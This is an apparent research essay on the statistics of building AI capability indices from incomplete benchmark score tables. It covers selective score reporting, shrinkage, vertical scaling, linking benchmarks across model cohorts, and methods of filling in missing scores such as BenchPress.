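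The cohorts should also be defined by something other than the scores. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish between selecting questions based on students' earlier answers and selecting them based on outside information such as education level. In their simulations, using a separate distribution for each group removed the bias when selection depended on outside information. When selection depended on earlier answers, the same method created a bias because it counted students' performance on those answers twice. Release date is therefore a sound basis for cohorts, but passing MATH Level 5 is not if models were run on FrontierMath because they passed it.

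### Penalties and priors on two real scales

Ho and colleagues use a default penalty strength of 0.1, which can't be compared directly with the 0.1 in the example because their fit measures errors in scores between 0 and 1, not in logits. Near 50%, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of 0.4 logits is an error of 0.1 in the score. The squared error is then 0.01 instead of 0.16, so the same penalty would count 16 times as much relative to the data.

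Other features of their data weaken the penalty. Their models average about seven scores each, compared with two in the example. On benchmarks with steep slopes, a small change in ability changes the score more. Their scale also spans few units, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so a small shift in ability represents a lot of progress.

One can test the effect of shrinkage by refitting the model at several penalty strengths. If the trend of 0.55 units a year stays the same as the penalty falls towards zero, shrinkage is not a serious problem. If the trend steepens, the penalty was probably making the fit understate progress. Comparing the trend with the spread within each year would also help, because the unit of the scale may change between fits.

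The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such pull on abilities or difficulties, because its prior gives equal weight to every value from −50 to 50. These values are in raw units, before Epoch AI converts the results to its published scale. The typical benchmark slope is 1 in these units, so the range covers about 100 logits on a typical benchmark. The index doesn't assume any relationship between ability and release date, and with flat priors it doesn't need to. Where old and new models share few benchmarks, the index should show wide uncertainty instead of too small a gap between them.

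The index still shrinks its slopes, because they share one prior whose spread is estimated from the data. A benchmark with few informative scores will therefore get a slope close to the typical one. If newer benchmarks were steeper or shallower than older ones, the shared prior would remove part of the difference from the estimates, just as a shared prior on abilities removes part of the gap between cohorts. But a shared prior is hard to avoid here, because a new benchmark's few scores often can't determine its slope.

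### When the score decides whether it appears

A developer that runs a test and publishes only good results breaks the argument above for every kind of fit. Suppose it publishes a score only if the score exceeds a threshold t. The reporting rule now involves the unseen score itself, so it cannot move outside the integral. The correct likelihood of a published score is

p(score | C, D) ÷ P(score > t | C, D)

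An ordinary fit leaves out the denominator. Because the denominator depends on ability and difficulty, leaving it out shifts the estimates, whether the abilities are free or share a prior.

Suppose a model's true expected score on a new benchmark is −2.5 logits, or 7.6%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. The developer publishes only scores above 10%, or −2.2 logits. Only 27% of such results would clear the bar, and those that did would average −1.89 logits, which is 0.61 too high. The error depends heavily on how far the expected score is from the threshold:

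| Expected score in logits | As a percentage | Share published | Average error in published scores, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 99% | 0.01 |
| −2 | 12% | 65% | 0.28 |
| −2.5 | 8% | 27% | 0.61 |
| −3 | 5% | 5% | 1.01 |

If other benchmarks determine the models' abilities well, most of this error will go into the new benchmark's difficulty, making it look too easy. If strong models determine the benchmark's difficulty, the fit will overestimate the weak models' abilities. The fit can also underestimate the slope. For example, if a stronger model is expected to score 50% (0 logits), its results will almost always be reported, while the weaker model at −2.5 logits will seem to be at −1.89. The apparent slope between them falls from 1 to 0.76.

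"Noise" here includes both luck in a single run and how unusually good or bad a model is at one benchmark for its overall ability. A model may differ in this way perhaps because its developer trained it for that kind of task. Rerunning the test would not remove this difference, and a developer who publishes only scores above 10% would be selecting on it as well as on luck.

A fit with free ability parameters is not biased when a developer skips a benchmark because it expects about 8% from the AI model's general ability, but it is biased when the developer runs the test, gets 8% and withholds the score. Correcting this bias requires a statistical model of the reporting process. In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), 13 such models were fitted to public benchmark results, and in 8 of them the estimated correlation between reporting and scores was at its limit of 1 or −1, a sign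 that the data could not determine it.

### Do the newest benchmarks look too hard or too easy?

Withheld low scores make a hard benchmark look too easy. Ho and colleagues, however, think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models do well on these benchmarks and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They did not measure this bias, but simple arithmetic supports their judgement.

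Suppose models C and D, with abilities 2 and 3 on the original scale, take a very hard fourth benchmark and score 2% and 5%. In logits, the scores are −3.89 and −2.94. That gives a slope of 0.95 and a difficulty of 6.1, about 3 units above the stronger model. Now change D's score by one percentage point:

| D's score | Slope | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.71 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| 6% | 1.14 | 5.4 |

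A score that is one point too low by chance raises the estimated difficulty by 1.3 units, while a score that is one point too high lowers it by only 0.7. If both errors are equally likely, the average estimate is too high. Scores of exactly zero are even less useful for estimating difficulty. Epoch AI's index enters them as 0.1% because its noise model can't produce a zero, so they show that a benchmark is hard but give little information about how hard.

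The penalty that Ho and colleagues use discourages extreme difficulties, so it works in the other direction, as do any low scores that developers withheld. The published table doesn't show which error is larger. That will become clear when models start to score near 50% and the difficulty no longer depends on extrapolation. Analysts can already check this for older benchmarks by fitting the scale to the data available at some past date and comparing the estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks at that time with today's estimates. Until someone does, forecasts of when models will reach 50% on a new benchmark deserve little confidence.

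### The index's four-score rule

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. A rule like this is probably necessary with flat priors, because a model that scored near zero on everything could have almost any low ability. But the rule selects models by their scores, so it can create a bias of its own.

The rule biases the scores of borderline models at both ends of the scale towards the middle. A model with exactly four scores, each with an expected value of 12% (−2 logits) and the same noise as before, has an 18% chance of qualifying, because each score has a 65% chance of exceeding 10%. When it does qualify, its scores are on average 0.28 logits too high. A model with four expected scores of 88% qualifies only when its scores fall below 90%, and they are then on average 0.28 logits too low.

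The effect is probably small for most models. A model with six scores well inside the range will qualify regardless of noise. Epoch AI also keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including those near 0% and 100%. Dropping every score outside the range would have repeated the developer's mistake in the previous example and made hard benchmarks look too easy.

Ho and colleagues' rule, which requires scores on more than three benchmarks, avoids this bias because it does not depend on how high the scores are. But it can admit models whose scores are all uninformative. For the index, it would be useful to list the models with four or five qualifying scores and check how much the results change when the minimum rises to six.

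### What simulations have tested

Simulations can check these arguments because the true abilities are known. But their results apply only to the kind of missing scores that the researchers simulated, and "not missing at random" can cover very different kinds.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated data in which difficulty affected which scores were missing. In one simulation, a mediocre drug was tested only at hospitals with mild cases and the best drug only at hospitals with more severe ones. Kang then varied the share of missing cells from zero to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 units. The rank correlation with true ability fell to 0.24 for simple averages at the extreme, but never fell below 0.993 for item response theory.

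This is strong evidence against averaging but little evidence about shrinkage. Kang's fit used a common normal prior for all abilities, and a rank correlation would not show whether that prior shrank the gaps between them. In the four-model example, a penalty of 1 removes almost two-thirds of the gap between cohorts and leaves B and C only 0.05 units apart instead of 1. The order is still right, so the rank correlation would be 1. Kang does report one encouraging estimate, of 1.97 for the best drug, whose true value was 2. But that drug had 200 simulated patients at each of four hospitals, enough data for the prior to have little effect. Kang also warns that scores missing not at random may still bias the estimates.

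Qu and colleagues tested three mechanisms on simulated tables of 1,000 models and 1,000 questions. In the first, up to 80% of answers went missing at random. In another, the chance that an answer was missing rose with its row and column number. The simulation drew abilities and difficulties without regard to position, so later rows did not hold stronger models, even though the gaps looked a little like a staircase. Their method remained accurate under both mechanisms, though it lost precision, as expected, as more answers went missing.

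Qu and colleagues' third mechanism hid every wrong answer to some randomly chosen questions, which is an extreme form of selection on the score itself. The widely used program mirt failed to produce estimates, but their own method still ranked the models well. One likely reason is that the other questions were intact and could be enough to determine the ranking. A developer that withholds bad results across many benchmarks would leave fewer benchmarks with complete scores to rely on.

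In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the distribution of abilities rather than the effect of deliberately removing scores. They simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. The estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. AI models can easily cluster in ability, so a single normal prior may cause problems even when no scores are missing.

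None of these results shows how much a staircase of gaps distorts the distance between cohorts. Anyone with a fitted scale can estimate this for their own data by simulation. They can treat the fitted abilities, difficulties and slopes as the truth, generate a full table of noisy scores, delete the scores that are missing from the real data, and refit. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how much of the known distance between cohorts the method recovers. To include the effect of selective reporting, they can also delete simulated scores below a chosen threshold before refitting.

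## Linking old and new benchmarks through shared models

A simulation of this kind assumes the fitted curves are correct, so it will not reveal whether a link benchmark favours one cohort over the other. This matters a great deal on a staircase. In the four-model example, only the Link column contains information about the distance between the older pair of models and the newer pair.

Schools have the same problem when they track students from grade to grade, since a third-grade test is too easy for sixth-graders. Putting tests for different grades on one scale is called vertical scaling. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) describes the usual design, in which the tests for neighbouring grades share some questions. Results on those questions show how far one grade is ahead of the other. Psychometricians call this the non-equivalent groups with anchor test design, because the groups differ in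 ability and the shared questions are the anchor test. A link benchmark serves as the anchor test for AI models.

Ho and colleagues use "anchor" differently, to mean the benchmark that sets the scale's zero point and unit. They tried other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande and found that the estimates barely changed. This is expected, because changing the zero point and unit should not affect anything else, so the result is not evidence that the links are sound.

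*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that linking is easier for AI models than for people, because a model can answer every question, which a student rarely can. The method splits a large bank of questions into subsets, calibrates each one, and aligns them through the models that answered all of them. This works well when one team runs all the models. Published scores from different years are more like school data, because each model has usually taken only some of the benchmarks, but there are far fewer models than students.

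### When a link benchmark favours one cohort

Training can distort a link in the same way as publishing only the best of several runs. Suppose the developers of C and D trained them on material similar to Link, which raised their Link scores by 0.4 logits but not their other scores. The fit then puts C at 2.4, D at 3.4 and New's difficulty at 3.4.

The gap between the cohorts has grown from 2 to 2.4, but the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted scores, are again all zero. The error appears only in the predictions for unobserved scores. For example, the fit predicts −3.4 for model A on New, but the true value is −3.

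A second link benchmark helps only partly. If all four models also took a clean benchmark, Link 2, the two links would imply gaps of 2.4 and 2, and the fitted gap would be 2.2. The disagreement would leave a residual of 0.1 logits, or at most 2.5 percentage points, on each of the eight link scores, which ordinary noise would easily hide. Even if someone noticed these residuals, the scores would not show which link was at fault.

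With three links, two of them clean, the estimated gap is 2.13. Dropping the faulty link lowers it to 2, while dropping either clean link raises it to 2.2, so the faulty link now stands out. But if training had raised the newer models' scores by 0.4 on every link, all three would give a gap of 2.4. The only way to find such an error is to compare the links with outside data, such as results on new questions of the same kind that no developer has seen.

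The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students across the United States, provides this sort of outside comparison for states' own tests. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) found that trends on state tests were about 0.05 standard deviations above NAEP trends in each two-year period. If that continued for ten years, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation. Teaching to the state test is one possible reason, though the tests also differ in content. NAEP trends are noisy, with a reliability of only 0.49 over two years, so a consistent disagreement between the tests is harder to dismiss than a single one, which would prove little.

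### How errors add up along a chain

A scale that runs from GPT-2 to the latest models needs several links in a row. Tong and Kolen give the example of placing grade 7 on the grade 5 scale by linking grade 7 to grade 6 and then grade 6 to grade 5. Each link adds its own error to the total distance.

Suppose m link benchmarks join two neighbouring cohorts, and n models from each cohort have taken all of them. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in one score, in logits. Let w be the standard deviation of the changes in a link's difficulty between cohorts, such as the 0.4 above. If every slope is 1 and the errors in different steps are independent, the variances add:

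variance of the total distance after k steps = k × (w² + 2s²/n) / m

With w = 0.4, s = 0.5, five models per cohort and two link benchmarks, one step has a variance of (0.16 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.13 and a standard error of 0.36 logits. After six steps, the variance is 0.78 and the standard error is 0.88 logits.

By the same formula, doubling the number of link benchmarks to four cuts the variance of a step to 0.065. Testing an unlimited number of models on the current two would reduce it only to 0.08, because every model would face the same altered benchmarks.

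*Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, by Briggs, links grades 3 to 6 in a chain using simulated data. Each grade has 1,000 students and a 20-question test, and adjacent grades share ten questions, so each student answers 40% of the 50 questions. The true gains are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits, and the estimates are 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The errors partly cancel, so the total is only 0.015 short of the true 1.8. But the simulated questions keep the same difficulty in every grade, so w is zero. Few AI benchmarks also have 1,000 models on each side of a link.

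Errors in the same direction do not cancel. If developers train each new cohort harder on last year's benchmarks, and each step is 0.4 logits too large as a result, six steps add 2.4 logits of false progress. That is almost three times the standard error from independent errors. Overestimation is quite plausible, since newer models come out after the benchmarks that link them to older ones. OpenAI described this kind of problem when it complained about leaked solutions to SWE-bench Verified. Kim, Gao and Kim (2021) raise a similar concern about a licensing exam whose questions had accumulated over years, where changes in difficulty may grow and build up over time.

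When the fit estimates slopes, each step must also convert one cohort's unit into another's, and these conversions multiply. If each conversion makes the unit 5% too long, the unit is 28% too long after five steps.

A benchmark that spans many cohorts avoids the chain. Tong and Kolen describe a school version, the scaling test, which students in every grade take alongside their own grade's test. It is hard to build, and many of its questions are unsuitable for any given student. The closest thing in AI may be METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long people need to do the task. Epoch AI notes that these measurements span models released from 2019 to 2025.

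Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that appear in both their data and METR's, and kept the rest for validation. They report an R² of 0.85, so ability accounts for 85% of the variation in that logarithm. This result is encouraging but only a weak test of the links. Both measures rise with release date, so they would correlate even if the links were poor. And if the chain overstated every gap in ability by 20%, a flatter line would fit just as well.

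### When the curve has the wrong shape

A link benchmark can also mislead even if no model was trained on it. The older cohort's scores cover the lower part of Link's curve, and the newer cohort's scores cover the upper part. The fit uses a formula to join the two parts, so any error in the formula distorts the estimated gap between the cohorts.

The formula has no floor for guessing, which is about 25% on four-option tests. It also has no ceiling, though Ho and colleagues point out that scores may level off below 100% when some of the benchmark's answers are wrong. The table shows how a floor or ceiling on Link alone would affect the four-model example if the analyst used the ordinary formula. The true gap is 2 in every row.

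| Range of possible scores on Link | Gap with all slopes fixed at 1 | Gap with slopes estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0% to 90% | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| 25% to 100% | 1.55 | 2.61 |
| 25% to 90% | 1.24 | 2.38 |

Guessing makes the older models look better than they are and narrows the gap when slopes are fixed, but it makes the gap too wide when slopes are estimated. Link's estimated slope comes from A and B alone, which sit near the bottom of the curve, where guessing has flattened it, so they differ by only 0.59 logits on Link instead of 1. The fit then applies this shallow slope to C and D, where the real curve is steeper, and overestimates their ability, even though it reproduces all eight scores exactly.

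A ceiling distorts ability estimates more as models approach it. Suppose two later models have abilities of 4 and 5 and are tested on Link with its 90% ceiling. With slopes fixed at 1, they would seem to be 1.1 logits ahead of C and D instead of 2. An analyst might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed, because the ceiling had compressed the differences in scores.

If the floor and the ceiling are known, the repair is to subtract the floor from the score and divide the result by the distance from floor to ceiling before taking logits. The floor is easy to work out from the number of answer options, but finding the ceiling usually requires checking the answer key.

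Overall fit is a poor guide to the right curve shape. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and both versions did about equally well in cross-validation, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87. The choice of shape matters much less for links based on mid-range scores than for links based on scores near 0% or 100%. A line with the same slope as the logistic curve at 50% stays within 2 percentage points of it for scores between 27% and 73%, but reaches 100% when the logistic curve is at 88%.

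### Why two abilities need two kinds of link

So far each model has had a single ability, which Ho and colleagues accept is a simplification. They cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, on almost the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first was general capability, and the second was what Burnham called "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Some errors in Ho and colleagues' own fit match this profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken.

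Epoch AI's correlations show how strong the general component is. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. Epoch AI's summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, though its analysis section swaps these two figures, presumably by mistake. Because the models' release dates vary widely, models of the same age probably differ more than these figures suggest.

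Doing the linking as a regression helps show why this matters for links. Among the newer models, the New score is always the Link score minus 1.5. Applying that rule to the older models' Link scores correctly gives −3 and −2 on New.

Ability can also be split into knowledge and tool use. Old and Link test only knowledge, and New tests the average of the two. C and D are as good at tool use as at knowledge, so their scores do not change. If the same is true of A and B, they would score −3 and −2 on New. But if their tool use is 2 logits worse than their knowledge, they would score −4 and −3. The published table is the same in both cases, and further testing on Old or Link could not distinguish them.

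A second link would settle the matter if it tested tool use, but not if it tested only knowledge. The regression also needs at least three newer models that do not all lie on one line when plotted by knowledge and tool use. If knowledge and tool use always rise together among the newer models, as they do in C and D, the regression cannot separate their effects.

Economists and statisticians have worked out the general condition, mostly for a different purpose. When states or companies adopt a policy at different times and never drop it, the outcomes they would have had without it are missing from then on. Sorted by adoption date, the table of outcomes without the policy looks like a staircase. Yan and Wainwright (2024), in *Entrywise Inference for Missing Panel Data*, break this staircase into simpler problems, each with three observed blocks and one empty one. *Inference under Staggered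 Adoption* (2024) takes the same approach to the Affordable Care Act. Without noise, and translated into benchmarks, Yan and Wainwright's estimate of the empty block amounts to

older models on New = (older on Links) × (newer on Links)⁺ × (newer on New)

where ⁺ stands for a generalised matrix inverse. The formula recovers the empty block only if the middle block, newer models on link benchmarks, has the same rank as the full table. The rank is the number of independent patterns, or factors, needed to reproduce the scores. A benchmark's difficulty counts as one of these, so a scale with one ability normally has rank 2 and a scale with two abilities has rank 3. The regression gets by with fewer links because its constant term takes care of difficulty.

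With noisy scores the requirement is stricter. Bai and Ng (2019), in *Matrix Completion, Counterfactuals, and Factor Analysis of Missing Data*, estimate the factors from the fully observed blocks. If r is the rank, L the number of link benchmarks and M the number of models that took all of them, one of their conditions is

M × L > r × (M + L)

For a scale with one ability, this requires at least three links and, with exactly three, at least seven models. For two abilities, it requires four links and thirteen models. A matching condition applies to the newer models across all the benchmarks they took. These are minimums, and Bai and Ng warn that their method does not suit small overlaps. They also show that the error in the empty block shrinks only as the overlap grows, in both links and newer models, so adding a hundred more old models, or fifty new benchmarks that only newer models take,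 does little to reduce it.

Two links that measure different mixes of abilities may still be too similar to estimate those abilities separately. Suppose one link is 60% knowledge and 40% tool use, and another is the reverse. After allowing for difficulty, a model's scores on the two links differ by only 0.2 times the difference between its two abilities. If each score has noise of 0.3 logits, the estimated difference between the abilities has a standard error of 2.1 logits. With a 90/10 split, the standard error would be 0.53 logits.

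AI score matrices also lack the guaranteed overlap found in the economists' tables. In Yan and Wainwright's staircase, one group of units is observed in every period, but hardly any AI model has scores on everything from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test from 2016, to the benchmarks of the past year. Scores in the far corner of the matrix can therefore be estimated only through the blocks in between. *Chain-linked multiple matrix integration via embedding alignment* (2024) extends an earlier method for two overlapping blocks to a series of them, but every overlap in the series still has to be good enough to link its two blocks.

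### What vertical scaling has taught schools

Test developers have been linking tests across grades for about a century and still disagree about how students' abilities grow. Louis Thurstone's method, which assumes that ability is normally distributed within each grade, tends to show students' abilities spreading out as they get older. Item response theory often shows the spread narrowing, which researchers call scale shrinkage. Tong and Kolen cite a 1986 paper by Wendy Yen for both patterns and list *Scale Shrinkage in Vertical Equating IRT* (Camilli, Yamamoto and Wang, 1993) among the studies in which the spread changed irregularly.

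Part of the explanation is that tests are often too easy or too hard for the people taking them. Camilli (1988), in *Scale Shrinkage and the Estimation of Latent Distribution Parameters*, concluded that shrinkage depends largely on how well the questions' difficulty matches the students' ability. A poor match increases estimation errors and leaves some students with no usable estimate. The same could easily happen to a cohort of AI models that has saturated most of its benchmarks.

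The way abilities are estimated also affects their spread. In Briggs's simulation, the true standard deviation is 1 in every grade, but the estimated abilities have standard deviations of 0.83 to 0.92 because the prior shrinks the estimates.

In 2009 Derek Briggs and Jonathan Weeks built eight vertical scales from the same Colorado reading tests, varying the response model, the linking method and the way of estimating ability. All eight showed growth slowing in higher grades, but these choices stretched or compressed the scale enough to change how large the growth looked. The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills use a scale on which the median student's gain each year is chosen in advance. That may be reasonable for a school report, but such a scale couldn't show whether AI progress is speeding up.

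Researchers agree more about whether to fit all the grades together. Joint calibration fits them in one run, while separate calibration fits each grade on its own and then uses the shared questions to put the results on a common scale. Tong and Kolen report that joint calibration gives more stable links when the response model is right, citing Hanson and Béguin's 2002 study among others. When the model is wrong, for instance because the test measures more than one ability, several studies found separate calibration more accurate. Separate calibration also gives two estimates of each shared question's difficulty, so analysts can see which questions differ in difficulty between the two grades.

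AI scales such as those of Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI use joint calibration, even though the evidence for a second component suggests that the statistical model is at least somewhat wrong. Joint calibration can still be reasonable because a single cohort of AI models may have too few scores to fit on its own, which is rarely a problem with thousands of students. A compromise is to fit jointly where there is plenty of overlap and to chain links where there is little. *A Retrospective Linking of ECLS-K and ECLS-B Reading Scores* took this approach with two groups of American kindergarten children tested in 1998 and 2006. The study first cut the tests down to questions that measured the same thing in both groups, then calibrated jointly within each group and linked across the eight years. *Matrix Completion When Missing Is Not at Random* (2023) found similarly, in simulations with staircase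 data, that estimating an empty block from the scores around it worked much better than fitting the full matrix at once, provided that the surrounding blocks were not too small.

### Checking the links in a score matrix

These results suggest a routine that an analyst can follow for each pair of neighbouring cohorts.

1. **Choose the links.** Look for at least three benchmarks on which several models from each cohort score between about 20% and 80%, and make sure that they test different skills. A benchmark with a shallow slope, such as WeirdML, can join cohorts that are further apart than a steep one such as ARC-AGI can. The price is precision, since on Epoch AI's index noise of 0.5 logits in a score is worth about 6 points of ability on WeirdML and 2.4 on ARC-AGI.

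2. **Make the scores comparable.** Check that both cohorts faced the same questions under similar settings, and correct for guessing and for known errors in the answer key.

3. **Fit each cohort separately and compare the difficulties.** If all slopes are 1 and each cohort's average ability is set to zero, a link's difficulty should fall by the same amount from the older fit to the newer one as every other link's. In the four-model example, Link's difficulty is 1 in the older fit and −1 in the newer one, which gives the correct gap of 2. Flag any link whose difficulty falls by much more or less than the average. With estimated slopes, first convert the newer cohort's unit by multiplying its difficulties by the ratio of the links' average slope in the newer fit to that in the older one.

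4. **Drop each link in turn and refit.** Report the smallest and largest gap. Ho and colleagues did something related when they dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and 95% of the resulting growth rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This shows that their result does not depend heavily on the exact choice of benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks at random does not single out the few links that hold the early years together.

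5. **Compare the joint fit with the chained one.** If they agree, the choice of method is not a concern. If they disagree, the likely causes are a second ability or a link that has changed, and the difference between the two answers is a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

The comparison of difficulties has little power in small samples. With noise of 0.5 logits and five models on each side, the change in one link's difficulty has a standard error of 0.32, so an error of 0.4 would be hard to detect. A link that passes the check with five models may therefore still have an error of that size. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take 13 models per cohort. Where a gap depends on one or two such links, running a few surviving old models on the new benchmarks would probably help more than any further analysis.

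The analyst can keep a flagged link in the data by giving it a separate difficulty for each cohort, as if it were two benchmarks. Its scores then still help to rank the models within a cohort, but they no longer affect the estimated gap between cohorts.

Whether to remove a linking benchmark whose difficulty has changed depends on why it changed. If solutions leaked, the newer models' extra points do not reflect ability, and the benchmark should be removed as a link. But if it is a coding benchmark and the newer models have improved more at coding than at anything else, removing it would hide real progress. The scores look the same in both cases. Testing the models on coding problems written after the newer models were trained would help to distinguish the two, because leaked solutions would not raise those scores.

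## Filling in missing scores

A calibration can skip empty cells, but other analyses need a complete table. A leaderboard average is only fair if every model has a score on every benchmark, and a standard principal component analysis can't handle gaps. The usual remedy is imputation, which fills the gaps with estimates. When the filled cells form a staircase, evaluators have tested few model-benchmark pairs like the missing ones, so the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions behind them.

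### Zeros

Entering a zero can be reasonable when a model would obviously fail. METR's time horizon covers models released since 2019, for example, and a model from that year is very unlikely to complete a software task that takes a person an hour. Suppose it completes half of the tasks that take people four seconds, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. An hour is 900 times as long as four seconds, so its odds on an hour-long task are 1 to 900, a probability of about 0.1%. Entering a failure without running the task would almost certainly be right, and would barely move a curve fitted to passes and failures. Anyone relying on the early part of such a trend should still check which failures were assumed rather than observed.

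Zeros are much riskier in a fit that uses logits. In the four-model example, A and B would score 4.7% and 11.9% on New, so two zeros look like small errors. But the logit of zero is minus infinity, so the analyst has to enter some small percentage instead, and the size of the fitted gap between the cohorts then depends mainly on that arbitrary choice. Entering 1% raises the gap from 2 to 3.0, and entering 0.1% raises it to 4.2.

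Filling in a missing score with zero is therefore safe only if the expected score is far below the noise in a measured score and the fit uses percentages or individual passes and failures. It is never safe on a multiple-choice test, where guessing earns points. Even a safe zero adds little information, because it cannot show which of two weak models is better.

### Column and row averages

Filling a gap with the benchmark's average assumes that the models without a score are as able as those with one. Filling it with the model's own average assumes that the missing benchmarks are as hard as the ones it took. A staircase breaks both assumptions. The table shows the results for the four-model example, in logits, after refitting the completed table:

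| Filled with | A and B on New | C and D on Old | Gap between cohorts | Gap in difficulty, Old to New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −3, −2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Column averages | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Row averages | −0.75, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Row plus column averages | −1.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 1.25 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

All three methods lose more than half of the gap between cohorts. Column averages leave B and C tied, and the other two methods rank B above C. The eight observed scores were enough to recover the true values exactly, so all of this error comes from filling in the missing scores.

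### Filling gaps with the calibration's own predictions

An analyst could instead fit the scale first and fill the gaps with its predictions. In the example, the predictions equal the four true scores. With real data they will contain errors, but refitting the scale to the completed table still gives the same abilities and difficulties. The original estimates already minimize the squared error in the observed cells and add none in the filled cells, so no other estimates can fit the completed table better.

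The analyst must fit the model the same way before and after filling, though. Suppose the analyst fills the missing cells using a fit with the penalty of λ = 0.1 from the earlier example, then drops the penalty because the table is now full. The estimated gap between cohorts is then 1.76 instead of 2, because the filled cells preserve most of the shrinkage.

Filling in the missing scores leaves the estimates unchanged but makes them look more certain, even though no new tests have been run. If each score has noise of 0.5 logits, the gap between cohorts has a standard error of 0.50, because it is estimated from the four Link scores. Software that treats all 12 cells as measurements reports 0.29. If the software also estimates the noise from the residuals, the four filled-in cells add residuals of zero, and the reported standard error falls to about 0.17.

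### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fixes this false precision by filling the table several times with different plausible values. For a capability scale, it would work like this:

1. Fit the scale to the observed scores.
2. Draw a set of abilities and difficulties at random from the range that the data allow.
3. Predict the missing scores from that draw, and add random noise of the same size as in real scores.
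4. Refit the completed table and record the result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then average the results.

Rubin's rules give the uncertainty of the average. The total variance is the average variance within the completed tables plus (1 + 1/m) times the variance between their results, where m is the number of tables. With many tables, the example gives:

| Treatment of the four missing cells | Standard error of the gap between cohorts |
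|---|---|
| Left empty | 0.50 |
| Filled once and treated as measured | 0.29 |
| Filled repeatedly with noise, but always from the same abilities and difficulties | 0.33 |
| Multiple imputation, all five steps | 0.50 |

Step 2 is easy to skip, but the third row shows that skipping it leaves most of the false precision in place. Done properly, multiple imputation only reproduces the answer that the original fit gave with the cells left empty. It is more useful when a later analysis needs a full table, or when the imputation can use information that the scale leaves out, such as a model's answers to individual questions.

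Multiple imputation does not correct a wrong assumption about why scores are missing. In the earlier case of 100 models, 60 published scores averaging 40% and the other 40 withheld scores averaging 25%, so the true average is 34%. Standard imputation would fill the gaps with scores around 40%. If scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the overall average would run from about 37.5% to 42.5%, which excludes the true average.

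Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, found the same weakness in survey data. They took 140 opinion questions from American surveys, removed half of the answers to each one and imputed them. They then checked how often a 95% interval for the link between each opinion and political ideology contained the true value. With a standard form of multiple imputation, it did so in 95.4% of cases when answers were missing at random, but in only 88.4% when whether an answer was missing depended on the answer itself. Dropping the incomplete rows gave 91.4% and 88.6%. Imputation therefore improved on dropping rows only when answers were missing at random, as it assumes. An analyst who suspects that developers withhold bad scores can lower the imputed values and see how the results change.

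### How BenchPress works

A calibration with one ability per model predicts that two models with equal ability will score the same on every benchmark. Low-rank matrix completion relaxes this by giving each model and each benchmark a few numbers and predicting scores from their products. BenchPress, the version that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built for benchmark scores, has four steps:

1. Convert percentages to logits, and leave other scores, such as chess-style Elo ratings, as they are.
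2. Standardise each benchmark's column by subtracting the average of its observed scores and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Predict each standardised score as an overall level, plus an offset for the model, plus an offset for the benchmark, plus a rank-2 term u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark.
4. Reverse steps 2 and 1 to return to the original units.

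The offsets are simple averages of the observed values. Alternating least squares then estimates the u's and v's from what the offsets leave unexplained. It starts with random values. It holds the v's fixed and solves a small regression for each model's u's, then holds the u's fixed and does the same for each benchmark's v's, repeating both steps until the values settle. A penalty of 0.1 on the squares of the u's and v's keeps them small. BenchPress runs this procedure from ten random starts and averages the predictions.

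Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it predicted hidden scores best. Two components also explained 91% to 98% of the variation in the blocks of the matrix with no gaps. In the completed matrix, the first component tracked general capability, and the second separated long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics.

The standardisation in step 2 is risky on a staircase. It sets the average of every column to zero, which makes the benchmark offsets and the overall level zero. A middling score on an old benchmark then looks the same as a middling score on a new one, even if much stronger models took the new one. In the four-model example, BenchPress's recipe predicts about −1 and 0 for A and B on New, which are the scores that C and D got. The true values are −3 and −2. Other answers also fit the observed scores, but the penalty favours this one because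 it requires the smallest u's and v's. Refitting the completed table gives a gap between cohorts of about 0.7 instead of 2.

BenchPress was designed for a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, where many more models connect the columns, so this small example is not a fair test of it. But the tendency to treat cohorts as equals comes from the method itself, and it should be strongest where the overlap is smallest. BenchPress's predictions are therefore a poor way to fill in a table before measuring progress between cohorts.

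### How accurate BenchPress is

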